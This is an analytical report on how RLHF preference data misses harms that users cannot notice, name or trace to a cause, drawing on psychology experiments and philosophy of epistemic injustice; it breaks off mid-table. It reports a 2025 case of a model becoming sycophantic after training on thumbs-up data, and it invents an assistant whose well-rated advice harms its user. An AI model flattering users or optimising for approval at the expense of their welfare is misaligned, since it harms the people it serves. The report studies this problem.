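# Learning human preferences from people who cannot name what is harming them

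## How human feedback trains an AI system, and where a harm can drop out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. People compare or rate answers, a program learns to predict those judgments, and the developer then trains the AI system to give answers that the program predicts people will judge favorably. The method assumes that someone who gets a bad answer can tell that it is bad and has some way of saying so. This is reasonable enough for a wrong date or a rude reply, but much less so for harms that build up slowly, that people feel only as a general worsening, or that they have no words for.

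In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. A designer writes the rule that sets the reward, which is easy for a board game and very hard for a household robot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the robot as one example of why researchers turned to people instead. Programs can also exploit badly written rules, for example by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. Having the machine copy human examples solves only part of the problem, because people often do not behave as they would want a machine to behave. Judging is easier than writing a rule or setting an example, since a person who could not write a good answer can often still pick the better of two.

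### Who gives the judgments, and on what form

Some of the people who judge a model's answers are paid. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual arrangement. The developer hires a data company, the two agree on detailed instructions, and annotators then talk with a model and choose between two of its answers. A small contract costs about half a million dollars and might last six weeks, with a batch of data delivered each week. Annotators often mark their choice on a scale, such as one with five points running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, used an eight-point scale, which does not allow a tie.

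Before fitting the reward model, developers commonly reduce the scale to a record of which answer won, so a slight preference and a strong one can count the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this loss of intensity as the drawback of pairwise comparison. The record also shows only which answer was better, and both answers may have been poor.

Annotators normally judge only the last answer in a conversation. Practitioners disagree about whether the person who wrote the question should judge the answer, because a model can flatter that person more easily than it can flatter a bystander. The more important problem here is that a bystander who rates advice about someone else's life does not have to live with the results.

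The other judges are users. Many assistants put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer, and some occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. Lambert notes that some developers train on these clicks, while others only use them to compare models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added thumbs data as an extra reward signal in an update that April. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter and validate users more than was warranted.

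### From judgments to a trained model

The standard procedure has three stages. Developers first take a language model that has learned from a huge body of text and train it on examples of good answers. Then they collect preference data, which are records of the answers people chose or the ratings they gave, and fit a reward model to those records.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. During fitting, it processes the recorded pairs of answers repeatedly. When the answer people chose does not score far enough above the one they rejected, a small adjustment raises the first score and lowers the second. A standard formula for pairwise choices sets the size of the adjustment. After enough pairs, the scores agree with people's choices fairly often, even on answers that nobody has rated. No workforce could read everything a language model writes during training,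 so the reward model scores answers in their place. It learns only from the text and from which features of the text tended to go with being chosen, so it has no information about how the rater felt the following week.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with. Without it, training tends to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly, because a reward model scores text unlike its own training data unreliably. Some variants skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the recorded choices, and Kaufmann and colleagues report renewed interest in them. These variants don't change the problem of missing harms, because the choices still define what counts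 as "better". In production, developers repeat much of this cycle, updating the data and the reward models each time.

By 2026 human judgments are no longer the only feedback used to train these systems. OpenAI's 2025 account lists several signals with different weights, including whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the company's written rules for its models, and pleases users. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution", a long document on how it wants Claude to behave and why. Claude uses the document to produce training examples and to rank possible responses, which annotators do in the older scheme.

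People still provide some of the feedback, though. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 listed "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool, unless they opt out, but does not mention ratings. The exact mix of human and AI feedback in the latest models is not public. AI-made preference data does about as well as human data in academic work, according to Lambert, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

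Written principles help up to a point with harms that users cannot report, because a principle can count against an answer that every user likes. But the company, instead of the user, must first think of the harm and write it down. The model that applies the principle may also bias the ranking, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns. Some of that bias may come from earlier human ratings.

### An invented example

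Ruth, an invented user, quarrels with her partner, mostly about money and whose parents to visit. Every night she describes the day's quarrel to an AI assistant. Its kind, sensible answers pick out what was unfair in what he said and suggest how she might put her side tomorrow. She likes each answer and presses thumbs-up. After a month, she is tenser at home, sleeps badly and snaps over small things. She does not know why, and if a friend pressed her, she would probably blame the long winter. In this example, the conversations are the cause, because they keep her dwelling on each quarrel for an hour when it would otherwise have died down. The developer has her thirty approvals but cannot see that the conversations are harming her.

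Relationships are a sensible place to look for this kind of trouble. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations overall, but were substantially more common in personal domains such as relationships and lifestyle. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later expressed regret, in words like "it wasn't me". Those users had found the cause of their trouble and could say what it was, but Ruth has done neither.

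Ruth's thumbs-up is a stated preference, which is what a person says they prefer when asked. Her coming back every night is behaviour. Her welfare, or how well her life is going, is separate from both. OpenAI's trials before a release look at usage patterns as well as ratings, and behaviour can seem a more honest guide than what people say. But Ruth rates the assistant highly and uses it a great deal, so checking one against the other would only reinforce the mistaken belief that it is good for her. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so training on them may fail to serve people's long-term interests. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Ruth's ratings correctly show that she liked the answers, but a developer would be wrong to read them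 as a report on how the answers affected her.

### What has to happen before a harm reaches the data

For Ruth's tension to have any effect on training, it has to get through a chain of five links:

1. She feels it.
2. She traces it to the conversations.
3. She can put it into words that someone else would understand.
4. The form she has in front of her accepts what she wants to report.
5. The developer records the report and keeps it in the data.

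*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes a similar chain for injuries that might end up in court. It starts with an "unperceived injurious experience". The person first recognises the injury ("naming"), then holds someone responsible ("blaming"), and then asks that party for a remedy ("claiming"). One of the paper's examples is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and grounds for compensation, only when they stopped taking this for granted.

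Felstiner and colleagues held that most injuries drop out early in this process, well before anyone talks to a lawyer. People do not see the experience as an injury, or they see it and blame nobody, or they complain to friends but never to the party responsible. A theory of disputes based only on court cases would therefore be badly wrong, as would a theory of politics based only on votes. Preference data has the same weakness as court records because it contains only what survived the earlier steps. But their evidence concerns legal grievances and does not give a rate of loss for people who use chatbots. Their terms also do not match the five links exactly. "Naming", for them, means telling oneself that an experience was injurious, which comes before any search for words that others would understand. "Blaming" requires a sense of having been wronged, whereas Ruth could find out that the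 conversations wear her down without thinking anyone had wronged her.

The last two links can fail even for someone who fully understands what is harming her. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer, but Ruth's harm came from a month of answers that were each fine alone. A side-by-side comparison would not help her much if both answers took her side, since she would have to prefer one. If she did mark one as much worse, converting her rating to a binary record would discard the "much". These faults are in the forms and databases, and a developer could fix many of them with a better form, but that would help less with harms that drop out earlier in the chain.

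A harm is **unattributed** when a person feels worse but does not connect the feeling with its cause. The chain breaks at the second link, which is Ruth's situation as first described. She has no reason to press thumbs-down, because as far as she knows the assistant is the one thing that is going well. If she is asked in a text box what was wrong with tonight's answer, she will leave the box blank because she knows of nothing wrong with it.

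A harm is **unnamed** when a person senses where the trouble comes from but lacks words or concepts that others would understand. Sometimes the words are missing because a group has had too little say in shaping the concepts that everyone uses, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice. When a harm is unnamed, the third link breaks. In a different version of the story, Ruth suspects the conversations. She notices that she comes to breakfast with the argument already finished in her head, and that she now thinks of her partner as a topic. When she tries to explain this to a friend, it sounds as if she is complaining that a computer was too understanding, so she drops it. She might still press thumbs-down, which needs no words, but the click would attach to a single answer, probably a decent one. A reward model fitted to that click would have only the answer's text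 as input, and might respond to its length or tone as easily as to anything that bothered her.

A harm is **unnoticed** when a person is worse off but doesn't feel that anything is wrong, so the chain breaks at the first link. In this version, Ruth isn't tense. She began telling the assistant things before she told her partner, and then instead of telling him. The couple have grown more distant, and neither much minds. It is unclear whether this is a harm. A doctor can settle that question for an undetected cancer, an example from Felstiner and colleagues. But they conceded that unperceived injuries can be identified only by choosing someone's definition of injury, and they expected research to be hardest where the matter is purely psychological. Fitzgerald and Dickins, in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, wrote of this line of research that many such experiences "simply have no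 hope of being recorded".

This report covers harms that people notice but cannot name or attribute to a cause, and stops short of harms they do not notice. Someone who feels tense, or uneasy about something she cannot describe, gives others some evidence to work from, however poor. If she feels nothing, an outsider has to decide what is good for her, which is a different and riskier undertaking. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Felstiner and colleagues pointed out that asking people about symptoms is likely to change both what they perceive and how ill they are. A researcher who asked Ruth, who is content, whether the assistant had come between her and her partner might therefore be finding a harm or starting one.

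## Why people misjudge the causes of what they feel

In the first version of her story, Ruth feels tense and blames the winter. Psychologists have produced mistakes like hers in experiments since the 1970s. They change something that affects what people choose or feel, then ask them to explain the choice or feeling. Most people readily give an explanation. It often leaves out what the psychologists changed, yet people seem no less sure of it when it does.

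### Four identical pairs of stockings

In 1977 the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and, under the guise of a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position. Asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, and many looked as if they thought they had misheard the question.

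People do not always favour the item on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists later experiments, with pens, chairs, chewing gum and pictures, in which people favoured the middle. But the direction of the bias matters less here than the fact that shoppers did not know position was affecting them.

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students could still recite the pairs, but hardly any gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people seldom observe the causes of their own responses, and instead settle on a plausible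 cause, much as a stranger guessing about them would, and believe they observed it.

If that is right, Ruth blames the winter because everyone knows that winters make people low. The idea that an hour of sympathetic advice can leave a person tense is much less familiar, so neither she nor a friend who tries to help is likely to think of it.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Their experiments therefore show that such errors happen easily, but not how often they happen in everyday life.

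Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, filmed two interviews with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group got the cause backwards, believing that his irritating accent and manner had made them dislike him. Similarly, a rater who likes an assistant's kind tone might come to think well of its advice, and then report in good faith that the advice was what they liked.

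### Moods that attach to the wrong thing

Ruth's trouble is a mood, and moods are especially easy to misread. *Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003) points out that people are angry *about* something but merely *in* a bad mood. When anger fades, it can leave an irritable mood with no link to what started it. Schwarz and Clore think that people often judge a thing by checking how they feel about it, without noticing. Whatever they feel at that moment then affects their judgment, unless something makes them doubt that the feeling is relevant.

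They had tested this twenty years earlier in two experiments. In the first, 61 students sat one at a time in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The experimenters told some of them that previous students had felt tense and depressed in the room, told others that it had made people elated, and told the rest nothing. Each student then described a happy or sad event from their own life and rated how satisfied they were with life as a whole. Describing a sad event lowered the ratings, except among students who believed the room was depressing. Those students blamed the room for their low mood, so they did not treat it as a sign that their lives were going badly.

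In the second, more famous experiment, an interviewer called 84 people on sunny or rainy days, pretending to be from out of town, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People gave lower ratings on rainy days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked, as an aside, how the weather was. According to the abstract of the original 1983 report, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, pointing to an outside cause removed the effect of bad moods in both experiments.

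The weather result has not held up well. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) notes that the reported effect was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is larger than the gap other researchers have found between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. In about 90,000 Australian survey responses, the effect of weather on life satisfaction was close to zero, and a study of a million Americans found no effect, even on days that were unusually cloudy or sunny for the season. Those surveys did not ask about the weather first or measure mood, so they test whether rain lowers people's ratings of their lives, not whether people misread their moods. Simonsohn says the theory may still be right.

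A more recent experiment gives the theory some support. For *Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic* (2020), O'Donnell, Wilson and colleagues telephoned 200 kidney transplant patients who were isolating at home. They began 114 of the calls, chosen at random, by asking how the pandemic was making the patient feel. Those patients then rated their satisfaction with life about one point higher, out of ten, than the other 86 did. This would fit the theory if the question helped them blame the pandemic for their low spirits. But they also said they were happier at that moment, by about 0.6 points, so a friendly question from the hospital may have just cheered them up.

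O'Donnell and colleagues suggest that people set a mood aside in this way only when they can blame something temporary outside themselves. Unlike a troubled relationship, winter fits that description, which gives Ruth another reason to blame the winter.

The experiment in the soundproofed room also suggests that asking Ruth about a possible cause could mislead her. The students were sad because they had just written about something sad, but they wrongly blamed the room because the experimenters had suggested it. A survey that asked Ruth whether the dark evenings were getting her down could convince her of the wrong cause, and one that asked whether her AI assistant was making her tense could get a "yes" from people the assistant had never harmed.

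### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some rounds the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked them to explain why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these rounds, or at most 26% counting suspicions they voiced later. In the other rounds they explained, often in detail, what had attracted them to a face they had turned down. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

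*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choice between two AI answers is swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had built for RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked the person to justify it. For four of each person's 20 choices, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs.

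One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus and how people came to associate it with the Devil. The next page showed the answer the participant had not chosen, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information" and cited its line about the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

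That case is not typical. Only 42 of the 200 justifications drew on the swapped text. Another 69 drew on the answer the person had really chosen, which was no longer on the screen, so those people evidently remembered something of their choice. A further 71 were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had not objected to any of them described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also cites a 2025 study of pupil size which suggests that some people in such experiments register the swap without saying so. People doing a short paid task could plausibly see something odd, take it for a glitch and carry on.

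Wu answers that awareness that people don't report makes no difference to a developer, because the database would hold the same record either way. The record would be the same, but the awareness matters for any attempt to do better, because a person who half-noticed that something was off might say so if asked in the right way.

The 91% is also not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong. Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, and nobody does that in ordinary annotation. Many professional platforms keep both answers on the screen, which should make a swap easier to spot, and most ask for no written reasons. AI raters sorted the justifications into types, although Wu checked the results. The experiment gives good grounds for doubting something narrower, namely that an annotator's stated reason shows why they made the choice. (Wu went on to train reward models on deliberately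 corrupted labels and found that the usual accuracy measure barely moved.)

Defending a swapped choice can also change what people want. In follow-up experiments that Wu cites, people continued to prefer the swapped face in later choices, and voters who had unknowingly defended the opposite of their own political answers shifted their voting intentions. If Ruth told a friend why her evening conversations were good for her, she might become more attached to them.

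### How giving reasons can spoil a judgment

Many developers would like to know why a person preferred an answer, but two experiments by Wilson and his colleagues suggest that asking for reasons, for example in a text box, can make the preference itself less reliable.

In 1991 Wilson and Jonathan Schooler gave students five strawberry jams to taste. Experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked the jams from very good to very poor. Students who just tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam had an average correlation of only 0.11.

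The second experiment, which Wilson and colleagues published in 1993, judged students' choices by their own later satisfaction rather than by expert opinion, since students need not like what experts like. Each student could choose a poster to take home, either a print of a well-known painting or something humorous. About 5% of those who simply chose took a humorous one, compared with about 36% of those who first had to write down their reasons for liking or disliking each poster. A few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less happy with their choice than those who had not.

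Wilson thinks this happens because some features of a thing are much easier to put into words than others. For example, people can easily say that a joke is funny but struggle to say what is good about a Monet. The reasons they write down therefore favor one option, and they change their judgment to match. This distortion should be smaller when people know a subject well enough to name what matters to them in it.

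Ruth could easily explain in a text box why she liked tonight's answer. She would write, truthfully, that it was kind, clear and practical, and writing this would probably make her approval firmer. The experiments used jam and posters, which are a long way from advice about a relationship. They are a reason to test such a box before relying on it, but they don't show how much harm it would do.

### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

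The shoppers and the students had a preference or a feeling but explained it wrongly. In other cases, people give a rating without having had any view beforehand. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this happens often in RLHF data, starting from two older ideas.

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question twice, some months apart, gave answers that were barely related. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered because someone had asked. Such answers are called non-attitudes. In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often do care about the considerations a question raises but have never weighed them, so they construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. This constructed preference shifts with the wording. For example, people choose differently when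 they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% death rate. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference is still evidence of what the person cares about.

Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories, making four in total. They tried out this taxonomy on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by the probable cause of the difference.

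| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example from PRISM | Cases (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment that depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the question got 47 and 1 | 4 |
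| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is still forming | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | 1 |

These numbers cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they do not mean that 57% of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also relied on the researchers' opinion of what a person could reasonably have a preference about. The overall rate of inconsistency is less clear. In the main results, 136 of the 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM (20%) were inconsistent, but an appendix gives about 55% for the same similarity threshold.

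The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests that someone might send to an AI system, and people rated only the requests, not answers to them. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that asked for much the same thing in different words. For three such pairs, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override the boron controls of a nuclear reactor, and 0 to essentially the same request in different words. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

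In the same ratings, Li and colleagues found that people tended to rate prompts involving immediate dangers, such as harm to children or self-harm, higher than prompts involving psychological or social harm. Even people who are looking for harm may therefore give little weight to the kind that Ruth suffers.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings, and split the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent raters changes whether the majority judges a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases.

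That figure comes from a simulation in which panels of five raters voted on each prompt. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the inconsistent half. Those add up to 28 of 150 prompts, or just under 19%, so the headline number seems to combine the two comparisons. Removing only the inconsistent raters changed 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

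The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, so someone who carefully told them apart within a theme would also give widely varying ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping inconsistent raters would lead to a better AI system. But their evidence makes it hard to treat unstable ratings as random noise that cancels out, because the people with the most variable ratings also tended to be the most lenient.

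They readily accept that many RLHF judgments are sound, especially when one answer is clearly better. A small retest supports this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They picked the same side again 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With only ten people, these percentages are rough.

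A developer could find unstable ratings by repeating questions, and Ghafouri and colleagues propose a graded set of such checks. Ruth's ratings would pass them, because she likes the answers every night and would like them again on a second reading or if the question were worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues would therefore count her preference as genuine, even though the conversations are harming her.

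### Being wrong about the cause and right about the feeling

Some philosophers think that psychologists have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the stocking study. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptics misunderstand what introspection is for. According to the paper, people can observe the process of deciding through introspection, but the hidden causes of that process are a separate matter. A shopper might correctly report that she compared two pairs, hesitated and chose one, without knowing that position had swayed her.

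This is a fair defence of introspection, and interviewers who guide people carefully through a past moment can get better accounts of it than by just asking "why?". It helps Ruth less, because she is missing the cause. She could describe her evenings accurately, including the relief she feels on reading each answer, without learning that they leave her tense the next day.

None of these experiments shows that people are wrong about *what* they feel. The students who blamed the soundproofed room were in low spirits, and the transplant patients had plenty to be unhappy about. Reports of feelings can also be unreliable, since one question about the pandemic changed patients' ratings of their happiness at that moment. But a person has much better evidence that she is tense than she has about why. A developer could take Ruth's word that she has been tense for weeks and still treat her explanation,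 that winter is the cause, as a guess.

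## When the words for a harm do not yet exist

In the second version of Ruth's story, she suspects the right cause but cannot explain it to a friend. She needs words her friend would recognise, and better insight into her own feelings would not help her much. Philosophers have argued for almost twenty years about why such words are sometimes missing and who is responsible.

### Fricker's account

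The argument began with Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice: Power and the Ethics of Knowing*. An epistemic injustice, for Fricker, wrongs someone as a knower. In one kind, prejudice leads listeners to believe a speaker less than they should. The other kind, hermeneutical injustice, can happen before anyone has the chance to disbelieve her, because the concepts she would need to explain her experience are missing. ("Hermeneutical" just means to do with interpretation.)

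Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, breaks the account into four conditions. A person suffers a hermeneutical injustice when:

1. She has an interest in somebody understanding something about her. The somebody can be herself.
2. She fails to make it understood because of a gap in the concepts that nearly everyone in her society can draw on.
3. The gap exists because some group is hermeneutically marginalised, meaning that its members have too little part in the work that produces and spreads concepts, such as journalism, politics, law and academia.
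4. She belongs to that group.

The last two conditions are there because Fricker does not count every gap in knowledge as an injustice. Her contrast case is someone whose medical condition affects their social behaviour but has not yet been named. The gap may hurt this person badly, but Fricker calls it bad luck because it didn't result from any group being excluded.

Critics have disputed this line. McGlynn, in *Epistemic Injustice*, reports Shelley Tremain's reply that people with conditions that others notice but do not understand are themselves a marginalised group, so luck has little to do with it. McGlynn also struggles to find the principle behind Fricker's verdicts. Fricker denies that the sick person is marginalised, but says that Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, is marginalised, if only briefly. Joe is an educated, straight white man whom another man stalks.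 Clanchy would still count Joe as a victim and would drop the fourth condition, since a gap that comes from one group's exclusion can also harm people outside the group.

The distinction between injustice and bad luck matters less to a developer looking for harms in preference data. A harm that nobody can name is missing from the data either way, and Ruth's trouble, which comes from a new technology, may well be bad luck. Marginalisation is still a useful clue about where to look. Fricker thinks that people try hardest to understand what it serves them to understand. If so, unnamed harms will be most common among people with little influence over shared concepts, and those with more influence will be slow to name them.

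### Carmita Wood and Wendy Sanford

Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. A promotion five years later brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) describes how he would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand where she could see him and jiggle his hand suggestively in his pocket. Under the stress, she developed chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She applied for a transfer, did not get it, and quit in 1974.

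Wood had two children to feed, so she applied for unemployment benefits. When an official asked why she had left her job, she could say only that her reasons were "personal", and the New York Department of Labor turned her down. In 1975 she asked for help from Lin Farley, a former colleague, and Farley's consciousness-raising group. The women in the group met to compare experiences, and all of them had been through something similar. They decided to hold a speak-out, needed a name for these experiences to use in the advertisement, and chose "sexual harassment".

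Clanchy uses an idea of Rachel Fraser's to explain why it would not have worked for Wood to tell the official that the professor made her uncomfortable. A concept fits a speaker's purpose if it leads the listener to the conclusions the speaker needs. The official was unlikely to conclude from "he made me uncomfortable" that Wood had suffered a serious wrong and deserved benefits, though an official who knew the term might well have concluded this from "he sexually harassed me". Ruth has the same problem. When she says the assistant is too understanding, her friend concludes that it is good at its job, and a developer who read the same words in a text box would probably agree.

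Fricker's other example is Wendy Sanford, who became depressed after having a child in the 1960s. Both Sanford and her husband thought she was failing as a mother because of her own shortcomings. In 45 minutes at a workshop on women's medical and sexual issues, she learned that she had postpartum depression, that many other women had it too, and that it was not her fault. McGlynn notes that somebody had to invent a term for what happened to Wood, while Sanford only had to meet people who already had one.

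The women's troubles also differed before they found the words. Wood knew who was making her ill. Sanford did not know what was wrong and accepted a readily available explanation, much as Ruth blamed the winter in the first version of her story. A missing concept can therefore stop people from tracing a harm to its cause as well as from describing it to others. Of the five links, Sanford's chain broke at the second and Wood's at the third.

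### Who failed to understand

Fricker wrote that Wood could not make sense of her treatment even to herself. Clanchy notes that several philosophers, including Rebecca Mason and Nora Berenstain, find this hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek help from a feminist consciousness-raising group in particular. On their reading, Wood understood well enough what had happened, but the official did not.

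*White Feminist Gaslighting* (Berenstain, 2020) also disputes Fricker's history, in which people first understood sexual harassment at work in the 1970s, when the Cornell group named it. Berenstain argues that women of colour in the United States had been analysing it for as long as they had been experiencing it. She says that by leaving them out, Fricker fails to treat them as knowers, which is the wrong her own book describes.

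In *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, Medina (2013) objects that Fricker discusses whether an experience is intelligible without specifying to whom. A woman may understand her experience and be able to discuss it with others in her position, yet be unable to make outsiders understand it. Labels come late in this process. Women whose husbands abused them found ways to express it, if only in fragments, long before anyone used the term "domestic violence".

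Fricker compares gaps in shared concepts to holes in the ozone layer, where the people who live under them get burned. Medina points out that people helped make the ozone holes. He thinks gaps in concepts likewise persist partly because listeners ignore people's first clumsy attempts to explain themselves, or substitute their own interpretation, for example by telling a woman that she is overreacting to "harmless flirting".

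People may also have the words and choose not to use them. Medina cites Patricia Hill Collins's account of why Black women in the United States long said little in public about sexuality, including sexual violence. Powerful institutions suppressed their voices, but many also stayed silent to avoid adding to the stigma on Black men, or to protect themselves. A user might likewise know exactly how an assistant is harming her and not want to type it into a company's text box.

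The critics seem to be right about Wood, who knew what the professor was doing and tried to get away from him. Sanford's case fits Fricker's original description much better. Fricker's view was also always closer to her critics' than the dispute suggests. McGlynn points out that even the 2007 book allowed for people who understand their own experience but cannot get others to understand it, and a later definition, which Fricker wrote with Katharine Jenkins, covers failures to make an experience intelligible "to oneself and/or to others". The two sides still disagree about which failure is more typical and whether anyone is to blame. Fricker holds that hermeneutical injustice is purely structural and has no culprits, while Medina thinks especially callous or inept listeners can be culprits.

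### When people have words and others will not use them

Two other philosophers have named ways in which listeners can be at fault. Gaile Pohlhaus uses "wilful hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a marginalised group has developed concepts that describe its experience well, but people in a dominant position refuse to learn or use them. Kristie Dotson uses "contributory injustice" for what this does to the speaker, whose listeners stick to their own prejudiced concepts and so prevent her from adding hers to the common stock.

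Dotson applies this to Fricker's example of a person with an unnamed illness. Realistically, people with such an illness would soon work out ways of talking about their symptoms, but would then meet listeners who did not accept their vocabulary.

People may fail to recognize a harm even when everyone knows the word for it. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that a familiar concept can crowd out a more accurate one. Her example is a champion student swimmer at Stanford University who sexually assaulted an unconscious woman. Everybody had the concept of a rapist, but many people imagined rapists as strangers or monsters and saw him as a "golden boy". The word "supportive" might have the same effect in Ruth's case. Once her friend thinks of the assistant as supportive, any new word for what it is doing to her has to compete with that one.

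The developer's fix depends on which of these things has gone wrong. If users have their own words for a harm, the feedback form has to accept those words, and the people who read the forms have to learn what they mean. If nobody has the words, a better form is not enough, because it can only collect descriptions that people are able to give. Wood's interview with the official shows how little an open question can achieve. He asked why she had left, and she was free to answer however she liked, but the record ended up with the word "personal".

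One way to tell the two situations apart would be to look at what users tell one another. If a phrase is common in their discussions but never appears in the feedback, the problem is probably the form or the people reading it. If there is no common phrase anywhere, the concept may still be forming, and half-formed remarks deserve more attention than they normally get. Some of the Claude users who regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted had got as far as saying "it wasn't me", which is the kind of first attempt to name a harm that Medina wants listeners to notice.

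Clanchy instead suggests removing the need to explain. If everyone in Wood's day had received a generous basic income, she could have left the laboratory without making an official understand why. On a small scale, an assistant could similarly let people limit certain kinds of conversation without giving a reason. This might help Ruth, though the developer would learn little from it.

### Users who cannot compare notes

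Farley's group could name sexual harassment because its members could talk to one another. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl argue that personalised online systems make this harder. Their premise is that people form concepts for new harms by comparing experiences, and need a forum to do so, like the seminar where Farley's students discussed unwanted advances.

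A personalised system selects different posts, adverts or videos for each person, based on a profile that the person often cannot see. People in a seminar room can see one another watching the same presentation, but someone watching a video that YouTube has recommended is usually alone and does not know what it has recommended to anyone else. Milano and Prunkl call this epistemic fragmentation. A woman who sees only adverts for low-paid jobs cannot tell whether everybody gets them, so she has little reason to ask why or to mention it to anyone.

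Fragmentation can interfere at any of three stages in a concept's development. The last column of the table lists what a feedback form could do about interference at each stage.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Example | What a form could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | Nobody has worked out the concept | Farley's group before it chose a name | Very little |
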